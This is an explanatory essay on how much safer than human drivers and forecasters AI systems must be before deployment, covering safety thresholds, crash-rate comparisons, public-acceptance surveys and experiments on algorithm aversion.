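# How much safer than humans an AI system must be before deployment

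## What it means for a machine to be safer than a person

Regulators have to decide how safe an AI system must be before it takes over a task from people. The people now doing the task sometimes cause harm, as when drivers hit pedestrians, radiologists overlook tumours or doctors prescribe the wrong dose. Machines that do the same work also make mistakes, sometimes different ones. Waiting for a faultless machine leaves the human errors in place, but approving a machine too early may add to them. For example, a company that wants to run driverless taxis might submit evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers do. An official then has to decide whether the evidence shows this and whether crashing less often is good enough.

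### Comparator, margin and threshold

The *comparator* is the human performance that the official measures the machine against, such as the average driver's. A machine that causes harm at the same rate as the comparator has reached *parity*. The *margin* is how much safer than the comparator the machine must be, and it can be zero. The *threshold* is the level of safety at which the official allows deployment. A relative threshold consists of a comparator and a margin, such as half the injury crashes of the average driver. An absolute threshold is a fixed limit, such as one death per set number of hours of operation, regardless of how safely people do the same task.

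*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two relative thresholds used in engineering. Under a "positive risk balance", an automated car must carry a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. Under GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be safer than existing or earlier systems. Read literally, GAMAB gets stricter over time, because once one company's car is safer than human drivers, the next company's car must be safer than that car.

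A familiar absolute threshold is a risk of one in a million. Econlib, an economics website, traces it to the US Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was as good as zero. The threshold is strict, given that each of us has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any hour. Aviation regulators also set absolute limits on aircraft failures. An absolute limit is convenient because it doesn't change with human performance, but it can block a machine that would save lives if the people it would replace far exceed the limit themselves.

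Lawmakers sometimes combine absolute and relative safety standards, not always consistently. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds wording in the German rules that, read literally, would prohibit all automated vehicles, because every vehicle carries some residual risk. The same rules require test cases that can show safety has "increased compared to the safety of human-driven vehicles".

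### Four things to fix before comparing

"Safer than a human" is an incomplete claim until someone has fixed the comparator, the unit of exposure, the severity of harm that counts and the conditions of use. The reason is visible in how engineers calculate risk. For each kind of situation a car meets, they multiply how often it meets that situation, how likely a crash then is, and how bad the crash would be. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* adds these products up over all the situations in which the car may operate:

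risk = sum over situations of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

Calling a machine safer than a person means comparing the total harm each causes. If one total covers quiet suburbs and the other a whole country, or one includes scratched bumpers and the other only injuries, the difference between them may have little to do with whether a machine or a person was driving.

The usual comparison is with the average driver, a rather lenient standard because the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or texting. Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged, against about 0.7 million for the US average, and concludes that the system is about seven times safer. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that this average includes drunk drivers and many older cars with no modern safety technology. Full Self-Driving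 (Supervised) is also a driver assistance system, which steers and brakes while a person must watch and be ready to take over. Tesla's figure therefore measures the system and its supervisor together, and is little evidence of how safe the system would be alone.

At the other extreme, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, compared its cars in one test with a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), who describe the test in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no such driver exists, because every real driver looks away at times. The model also has the advantage of trying braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeping the best result. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions where the modelled driver had to respond to someone else's surprising move, the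 model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. The careful and competent driver of British law is also a stricter comparator than the average driver.

A regulator could also compare the machine with the best available alternative, which may not be a human driver in a car. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than mass transit. A robotaxi that is only as safe as a human-driven car therefore adds risk for a passenger who would have taken the bus. In medicine, the best alternative may be a doctor assisted by the machine. Software that reads scans better than an unaided radiologist could still do worse than a radiologist using the software.

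A comparison also has to account for exposure, such as miles driven. Ten crashes in a million miles is a worse record than fifty in a hundred million, so a crash count alone is close to useless. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo observe that the crash reports US regulators publish don't include miles driven. For medical software, the unit might be a scan or a prescription, and the choice can make the machine look safer than it is. If nearly everyone who comes for screening is healthy, a program that misses half of all disease will still have very few misses per scan.

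How much safer a machine appears than a person can depend on the severity of the crashes counted. In an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury than the human benchmark, but only a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the difference in deaths. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from researchers in industry, insurance and universities, warns against extrapolating from minor crashes to serious ones, because the two often have different causes. It also describes a difference in reporting. When it was written, US rules required driverless-car companies to report crashes with any property damage, whereas people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police and leave out about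 a third even of those with injuries, so comparing the two sets of reports directly makes the machine look worse than it is.

Crash counts leave out some harms. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation may avoid a collision but delay a fire engine, and Koopman and Widen argue that standard safety definitions were not written with such losses in mind.

A driverless car does all the driving without supervision, but only within set limits of place, weather and road type. In 2022 Waymo's taxi service did not use limited-access highways, so human mileage on those highways did not belong in a comparison with it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles improves the comparison, but that its quality still depends on how well geography and operating conditions match and how the human benchmark is constructed.

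### One machine, three verdicts

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that human drivers in a city have 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Sober, attentive people drive 80% of those miles and have 200 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Drunk, tired or distracted people drive the other 20% and have 1,200 (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 1,200 = 400). A driverless car on the same streets in the same weather has 200.

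| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Cyclist hurt | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Sober, attentive driver | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Driverless car | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The car has half as many injury crashes as the average driver, but it is no safer than a sober, attentive one. It also hurts cyclists one and a half times as often as the average driver and twice as often as the attentive one. An official would approve this car if the threshold were half the average driver's injury crash rate, but would reject it if the threshold required any margin over sober, attentive driving.

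The added risk to cyclists is a separate problem. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses the term "risk transfer" for cases where total risk falls but some people's risk rises. Here, for every 100 million miles, the city has 220 fewer crashes among everyone else and 20 more among cyclists. Arithmetic can't settle whether that trade is fair. Kusano and colleagues at least make such a trade visible by requiring performance comparable to or better than the model driver's, both overall and for separate groups of scenarios and road users.

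The benefit also depends on whose driving the car replaces. Each mile removes a great deal of risk if the passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but leaves the total risk unchanged if they would have driven sober.

Claims about safety margins use either percentages or multiples. If a machine has a fraction *f* fewer crashes than the comparator, it is 1/(1 − *f*) times as safe. For example, 75% fewer crashes leaves a quarter of them, so the machine is four times as safe. Conversely, a machine that is *k* times as safe reduces crashes by a fraction 1 − 1/*k*. Tesla's "seven times" is a reduction of about 86%, and Waymo's reductions of 80% and 55% correspond to being five times and about 2.2 times as safe.

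Multiples can mislead at the high end. If the human drivers used for comparison have 100 crashes, going from equally safe to twice as safe prevents 50, while going from five times to ten times as safe prevents only 10 more, though both steps double the multiple. This is one reason to prefer incidents per unit of exposure, which Scanlon, Teoh and their co-authors recommend, to miles per collision, which Tesla reports. Unlike miles per collision, incidents per unit of exposure rise and fall in proportion to the expected number of crashes.

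### Acceptance, blame and permission

People debating how much safer than a person a machine should be often fail to separate what the public will accept, whom the public blames when something goes wrong, and what a regulator should require.

Surveys can measure how safe a machine must be for people to accept it. Most drivers rate themselves above average, so the promise of a car "safer than the average driver" does not appeal to them, according to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026). Blame is a judgement about a particular event, and it can differ from acceptance. Someone may agree that driverless cars are safer overall and still condemn the company more harshly than she would a human driver for an identical crash.

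Neither attitude settles what an official should require. She might have good reason to approve an unpopular machine that prevents many deaths, or to refuse a popular one that endangers cyclists. But she cannot ignore attitudes, if only because a car that nobody will ride in prevents no crashes. They are even part of how ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Applying this definition requires finding out what society considers acceptable.

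### How safe is safe enough

Researchers were studying how safe a technology must be well before there were driverless cars to license. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to address this question in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He reasoned that trial, error and correction lead society to an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes, so analysts can infer that balance from historical data. His best-known result was that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary risks that bring the same benefit. He also concluded that the acceptable risk grows with about the cube of the benefit.

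Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis on Starr's own data and got different results. His line for involuntary risks rested on four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no benefit figure and was placed arbitrarily on the graph. Without that point, risk rose with the sixth power of benefit instead of the cube. For voluntary risks the best fit was a power of 1.8. The two fitted lines crossed, so no constant ratio separated them, whether 1,000 or any other. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control matter to people. Both are relevant to a driverless taxi, because its passenger has given up control and a pedestrian crossing in front of it never chose the risk.

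In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Half of the judgements were that the activity or technology should be safer. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein later interpreted the gap between existing and desired risk in this and similar studies as a sign that people were dissatisfied with the balance that markets and regulators had struck. If so, this is a problem for Starr's method, which treats the existing balance as the one society wants.

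The questionnaires also showed that voluntariness was only one of several influences, along with familiarity, control and the potential for catastrophe. *Rating the Risks* reports that experts' ratings of risk closely followed the yearly death toll, while lay people's ratings followed it only moderately and rose with dread. Slovic and colleagues suggest that at least part of this difference arises because people treat an accident as information about trouble to come. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in 1979, for example, caused no immediate deaths but still shook the whole industry. Someone who reacts strongly to a crash with no victims therefore need not be confused about the number of victims.

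Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online. Anyone who called an activity too risky had to complete the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer". This time only about a quarter of the judgements were that the activity or technology should be safer, and the average answer for commercial aviation was that it could be somewhat riskier. Motor vehicles were an exception, as participants who had rated risks first wanted them 7.9 times safer on average, and those who had rated benefits first wanted them 4.7 times safer (87% and 79% less risk). The sample was small and the answers varied considerably, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. But participants were judging ordinary cars driven by people. When respondents in later surveys want driverless cars to be several times safer than human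 drivers, some of that demand may therefore reflect discontent with how dangerous driving already is, rather than suspicion of the machine.

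## Surveys of how safe people want driverless cars to be

Survey results on how safe a driverless car should be range from slightly safer than a careful driver to hundreds of times safer than today's traffic. In nearly all surveys, people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, but how much safer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### A margin inferred from accepted risks

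One widely reported margin, four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, comes from a survey in which respondents judged death rates rather than naming a multiple. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, randomly divided 499 residents of Tianjin, China, into two groups. One group judged a series of death rates from ordinary traffic, and the other judged the same rates from driverless cars. For each rate, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, respondents said whether they would never accept it, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept or fully accept it.

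Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, explain how the multiple follows from these answers. They count the last two answers as acceptance and work out what share of each group accepted each rate. The share falls steadily as the risk rises, by 17 or 18 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The fitted lines for deaths in the Tianjin data are:

human-driven cars: share accepting = −0.535 − 0.079 × ln(risk)

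driverless cars: share accepting = −0.539 − 0.072 × ln(risk)

Here the risk is the chance of death per person per year. Setting the share to 0.5 and solving for the risk gives the death rate that half of each group would accept. This is about 2.1 per million people a year for human-driven cars, a little over four times the 0.5 per million for driverless ones.

Half is an arbitrary share, and the multiple depends on which share is chosen. It is 3.3 at the death rates that 30% of people would accept and 6.4 at those that 80% would accept. "Four to five times" summarises six multiples, which average 4.7. When Liu, Wang and Vincent ran the survey with 549 people in South Korea, the multiples for deaths ranged from 3.0 to 8.7 and averaged 5.5. For injuries, the average was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China. The required safety margin therefore rises with the share of the public that must accept driverless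 cars, and it also depends on whether deaths or injuries are counted.

The death rates that respondents said they would accept are hard to take literally. China's actual rate was about 188 road deaths per million people a year, roughly 90 times what half of the Tianjin respondents would accept from human-driven cars. Ordinary cars would have to come off the road to meet that standard, yet about seven in ten respondents held a driving licence. People also find very small probabilities hard to judge. The multiple between the rates accepted for human-driven and driverless cars is more robust than the rates themselves, because any exaggeration common to both groups cancels out. But Liu, Yang and Xu also compared the driverless rate directly with real traffic deaths, and the demand for cars hundreds of times safer comes from that comparison. According to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic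 fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, the global death rate was 350 times the rate that half of the respondents would accept from driverless cars.

Liu, Wang and Vincent asked Korean students to imagine either a taxi whose driver had average safety or a driverless taxi that was equally safe. On a ten-point scale, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for the human driver and 4.6 for the driverless taxi. They then described a driverless taxi five times as safe to another 120 Koreans, whose willingness averaged 5.6, no longer significantly below the human driver's score. This is consistent with a required margin of four to five times, but a smaller margin might also be enough, since they didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe. People still felt more fear and dread about the safer driverless taxi than about the human driver.

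In the comparison at equal safety, the statistical analysis linked people's lower acceptance of the machine's risk to lower trust in its driving. That lower trust could be prejudice, since the question stipulated equal safety, or it could be reasonable doubt that the car would be as safe as stated. A taxi driver with an average record is familiar, but these students knew of a driverless car with an average record only from the questionnaire.

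### Drivers who think they are better than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) conducted three preregistered studies that directly asked 4,566 Americans how much safer than human drivers they wanted driverless cars to be. The first used a nationally representative sample of 1,745. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered driverless cars, and the other half imagined that the companies had measured the safety of their human drivers. Respondents then set the lowest level of safety at which they would ride, on a slider from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents).

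Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Acceptance rose slowly when the car was 50%, 75% and 90% safer, and many people were unwilling to ride even at 90%. At 75% and 90%, respondents were significantly more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe driverless car.

Shariff and his co-authors attribute these demands to two biases. One is algorithm aversion, which psychologists had named in earlier experiments on forecasting. People with this bias prefer a person's judgement to an algorithm's even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. The other is the better-than-average effect, most people's tendency to rate their own skill above average. The median respondent said 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to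 be safer than 76% of American drivers.

The second bias, people's tendency to overrate their own driving, could be enough to make a good car fail. Suppose a car is safer than half of all drivers, and people accept it only if they believe it drives more safely than they do. If everyone knew their own rank, 50 in every 100 drivers would refuse the car, with good reason. But Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that over 80% of respondents ranked themselves above the middle. At that rate, more than 80 in every 100 would refuse, and at least 30 of them would be turning down a car that drives more safely than they do. About half would still refuse a car safer than 75% of drivers, though only 25 in 100 would have a sound reason to.

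The same rule comes close to the result of the first survey, in which 93% of people thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver. Under the rule, only about 7% would accept a car 10% safer than the average driver, and 11% did.

Some of these refusals may be sensible. At most half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, but far more than half can be safer than the *average* if a dangerous minority causes a large share of the crashes. In the hypothetical city with 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles, sober and attentive people drove 80% of the miles and had half the average crash rate. They would double their risk by switching to a car that only matched the average. This can't explain the answers to the ranking question, on which most people still overrate themselves, so the bias is real. But many drivers who judge themselves correctly would be at greater risk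 in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

If people demand very safe driverless cars because they overrate their own driving, lowering their self-ratings should reduce that demand. In the third study, with 1,925 people recruited online, Shariff and his co-authors told half the participants about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one of the examples. This lowered the average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety that people required of a human driver, but had no significant effect on what they required of a driverless car. On average, participants across both groups wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79%.

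In the surveys, people who rated themselves highly did demand more of driverless cars, but the experiment suggests that their self-ratings were not the reason. Shariff and colleagues concede that the causal link may be weak. Algorithm aversion is not a complete explanation either, because it partly restates the finding that people ask more of machines. It also does not easily account for the second survey's regression, in which people who ranked themselves above the 75th percentile had about the same odds of accepting a human driver at that level as of accepting a machine. The preference for the human came mainly from people who ranked themselves lower.

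The third study's timing may also matter, because it took place in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

### Riding in a car and allowing it on the road

A person's opinion of her own driving is relevant to whether she should ride in a driverless car, but much less relevant to whether other people should. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) asked an online sample of US drivers about both. He again found the better-than-average effect, and most drivers wanted a driverless car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one or buy one. Most also wanted this before they would allow such cars on public roads.

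The last demand is odd. If someone thinks she drives better than most people, then by her own account a car somewhat less safe than she is could still be much safer than the drivers around her, and she would benefit from their switching to it. If she is right about her driving, she has a reason not to use the car herself, but not a reason to keep everyone else from using it.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites work with a nationally representative sample in which consumers preferred less automation for themselves than for others, because of how they rated their own driving. The paper also analyses a Pew Research Center survey to test whether alarm about other drivers makes people favour machines. Concern about speeding, drunkenness and phone use nearby went with slightly more favourable views of AI driving. It also went with less enthusiasm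 for AI in general, which in turn went with less favourable views of AI driving. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so concern about other drivers had little overall effect on support for AI driving.

### Smaller demands in British surveys

British respondents have asked for much less when the question offered them a particular car instead of a slider. In December 2024 DG Cities, a consultancy, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people about cars of different safety. The comparator was the "competent and careful" driver, a legal standard whose meaning Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues explored with the public for the Department for Transport. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, gives the results:

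| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Almost no respondents would use a car that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver, but a majority would use one that was slightly safer. A competent and careful driver is already safer than the average driver, so "slightly safer" may mean a good deal safer than average. The responses don't show how much safer, because respondents used their own ideas of "slightly" and of a careful driver, and many probably had themselves in mind as that driver.

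A second DG Cities survey, in February 2025, asked about support for introducing driverless cars widely. According to TransportXtra, a transport news site, support rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if serious injuries and deaths fell by 5%. At least two differences between the questions may explain why this looks like the opposite of the American finding that 11% would ride in a car 10% safer than average. The American survey asked about taking a ride, while this one asked about a policy. Cutting national casualties by 5% is also harder than making a car 5% safer. If driverless cars did a tenth of all driving, they would need about half the casualty rate of the drivers they replaced to bring the national total down by 5%.

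The respondents also knew little about the risk they were comparing the cars with. Crashes on Britain's roads killed or seriously injured 29,711 people in 2023. Asked to guess the number, 92% guessed too low, and the average guess was 11,402. Suraci thinks this ignorance makes the case for driverless cars seem less urgent than it is. A respondent who demands a car "much safer" than people may also be greatly underestimating how dangerous human drivers are.

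### Stated demands and actual rides

Most of these respondents were judging cars they had never ridden in. By 2026 residents of several American cities could order a ride in one, and how many do so gives some idea of how well the surveys predict behaviour.

Public opinion of driverless cars remained poor. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, from February to May 2026. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). In Britain, 73% of people were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. But people may be uneasy for reasons other than safety. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving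 cars*, writes that Britons most fear job losses, which no safety margin would prevent.

Meanwhile, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to an analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Growth had been uneven, with a dip in the summer while the company kept its cars off freeways. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service also opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing it to 14 cities, after tens of thousands of people had signed up for access.

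People may still mean what they tell surveys, because a small minority of willing riders can keep a fleet busy while most people stay away. September's total was about 357,000 rides a week. If riders averaged two a week, fewer than 180,000 people would account for all of them, or less than one Californian in 200. In the Los Angeles survey, 5% of residents had used a driverless service in the past year, compared with 28% who had used Uber or Lyft, though the driverless service did not cover the whole county.

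The riders have not necessarily lowered their standards either. In the early comparison over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars were already five times as safe as human drivers, measured by injury crashes, which is about the margin found in the Chinese and Korean surveys. The rides therefore can't show whether the public would accept a smaller margin. A service that passengers knew to be only 10% safer than the average driver would test this, but the evidence here includes no such service.

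Riders also base their choices on factors that the surveys of acceptable risk left out. In Los Angeles, 23% of residents rated driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A woman travelling alone at night might reasonably accept some doubt about the car's driving to avoid being alone with a stranger.

Riding in driverless cars also appears to make people more favourable towards them. Intertraffic's *Over half in UK not ready for autonomous vehicles* reports that in an earlier British trial, the share of participants who agreed that driverless cars would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3% before the rides to 83.6% afterwards. The participants had agreed to take part in a trial, and most were favourable from the start. More importantly, passengers can learn almost nothing about rare crashes from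 a pleasant ride. The average driver in the hypothetical city has one injury crash every 250,000 miles. Even at that rate, a passenger taking rides of 4.25 miles, Waymo's recent average in California, could expect nearly 59,000 of them for each injury crash. Regulators therefore can't treat rising acceptance among riders as evidence that the cars are safe.

### Whether advocates stress safety too much

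Shariff and his co-authors conclude from their surveys that supporters of driverless cars should talk less about safety. They object first to the promise, often made by advocates, that the cars would eliminate 90% or more of road deaths because human error is the immediate cause of about 94%. That reasoning assumes that a machine would avoid every one of those crashes and cause no new kinds. Verifying a modestly lower death rate would also take billions of miles of driving, so the first customers would have to take the promise on trust.

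A broken promise of safety may do more damage than no promise. The paper cites experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on "betrayal aversion", a particular dislike of being harmed by things that are supposed to protect us. People awarded larger punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If the public thinks of driverless cars as safety devices, the first deaths will look like betrayals. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a period that included the Uber death. The polls can't show whether earlier promises made that reaction worse.

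The authors also argue that safety is a weak selling point even when the claim is true. An American driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 570, and most drivers think their own chance is lower, whereas they endure the commute every day. Waymo's marketing now relies partly on benefits other than safety. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes a plan that offers priority matching, free cancellations and loyalty credits.

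The British results are evidence against applying this advice to public debate. A modest reduction in casualties was enough to win over many British respondents who had not supported driverless cars, and Suraci recommends telling the public more about road deaths. Hardly anyone in Los Angeles thinks the cars are safe from crashes, and saying nothing about safety would leave that view unchallenged. The advice is more convincing as a warning against unproven promises, and as a way to sell rides to people who are already willing. Someone deciding whether to allow the cars on her street has good reason to ask about safety first, because she bears some of the risk even if she never rides in them and gets the convenience only if she does.

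## Experiments on trust in algorithms that make mistakes

Surveys alone rarely show whether people distrust driverless cars out of prejudice or reasonable doubt. The forecasting experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name can distinguish the two better, because researchers can show people an algorithm's record next to a person's and ask them to bet money on the algorithm or the person.

### Betting on a person or a model

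Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas usually forecast better than people do. In a review of 136 studies on human health and behaviour, the formulas' average advantage was 10%. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked why people still choose human forecasters. They suspected that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes but are more patient with a person.

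In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read the files of real past applicants, which included test scores, work experience and interview ratings, and forecast how well each applicant had gone on to do compared with classmates, as a percentile. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same forecasts from the same information.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups for a practice stage. One group forecast the success of 15 applicants and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants alongside the true results. A third made its own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the fourth skipped the practice. In the next stage, which covered ten more applicants, participants earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. Before it began,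 they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

The model was the better bet. It would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors, which were larger on average, did not make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves. Their confidence, rated from 1 to 5 at the end, followed the same pattern:

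| Forecasts seen in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own only | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's only | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

On average, seeing the model's forecasts lowered participants' confidence in it by about half a point, while seeing their own forecasts lowered their confidence in themselves by less than a tenth of a point.

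The people who saw both sets of forecasts are the most informative group. Someone who has seen only the model's errors might reasonably guess that she would do better, but those who saw both had evidence to the contrary. Across the paper's five experiments, 83% of them had watched the model beat the human forecaster, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Even those who had watched it win were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

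The effect persisted when the model's advantage was larger. In another task, participants guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and his co-authors repeated this experiment with 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and they found the effect again.

Some of the loss of confidence was justified, however. In the admissions task, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18%, so seeing the errors had made people's opinion of the model more accurate. They went wrong in comparing the model with themselves. They also greatly overestimated their own accuracy, and seeing their own errors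 reduced this overestimate less.

Some of this aversion came from people's attachment to their own judgement. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. They seemed more willing to bet on the model than people choosing between the model and themselves. Seeing errors lowered their confidence in the stranger by about 0.2 points and in the model by about 0.4. Taxi passengers, who would otherwise be driven by a stranger, may therefore be less averse to an AI driver than car owners who would otherwise drive themselves.

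### Explanations for algorithm aversion

One explanation is that people think algorithms cannot learn. In four of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants rated the model better than the human forecaster at weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A fixed formula does not learn, and the ability to improve can be a good reason to keep a promising beginner in a job. But it was no reason to rely on the person's forecasts here, because participants got no feedback to learn from during the paid round. The ratings are also weak evidence about why participants chose as they did, since the experiments did not vary whether the algorithm could learn.

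Another explanation is that people want some control over the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested this by having 288 people forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants were told that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and could choose between its forecasts and their own. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it.

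Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by less than 5 on average. They also earned more than participants who could not change the forecasts, because more of them relied on the model. In a later experiment, tightening the limit on adjustments did not change how many people chose the model. A tight limit should have put people off if they wanted control only to correct serious errors, so they seem to have cared about having some say, however little.

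Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer a third explanation, based on nine experiments with 4,820 people. They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by 1 bothers them more than going from an error of 10 to 11. Someone who feels this way will take a risk for the chance of being exactly right. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 1, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 3 the other half. If a user's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square root of the error, the user will be about 13% less dissatisfied on average with the person's forecasts, even though the person's average error is 50% larger.

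| Forecaster | Error | Average error | Average dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person | 0 or 3, equally often | 1.5 | (0 + √3) / 2 ≈ 0.87 |

The person's average error is 50% larger, but the user is happier with the person.

In an experiment in Dietvorst (2025), *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, about 500 people predicted the output of a "number machine" for 20 rounds and also saw a model's predictions. For half of them, the model was always off by 1. For the other half, it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest. Both models had an average error of 1 and would earn participants the same bonus, while participants' own predictions were off by an average of 1.77. Yet only 36% of participants who saw the model that was always off by 1 chose it over their own predictions, compared with 51% of those who saw the model that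 was sometimes exactly right.

People do give some weight to large errors. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, 92% of participants preferred a model that was always off by 1 to one that was perfect in two rounds out of ten and off by 4 or 8 in the rest.

Diminishing sensitivity would explain why people reject even the best possible algorithm when outcomes are hard to predict. The less predictable the outcome, the less often any forecaster can be exactly right. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, describes experiments in which people switched to their own predictions as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They believed their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

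This cannot be the full explanation, because participants in the 2015 airline task thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among those who thought so, 63% of people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

People may also hold algorithms and human forecasters to different kinds of standards. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal. They stayed with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. In regulatory terms, they applied an absolute threshold to the algorithm but not to the person.

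### When people prefer the algorithm

In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported experiments with the opposite result, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings can both be true if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes. Participants in the 2019 experiments were not shown how the algorithm had performed, and participants in the 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts were also more confident in the model than in themselves.

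A study's definition of aversion also matters. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) distinguishes people who reject an algorithm even though it performs better from those who prefer a human in the abstract, without clear evidence about which is better. Only the first group is clearly making a mistake, at least if accuracy is all they want.

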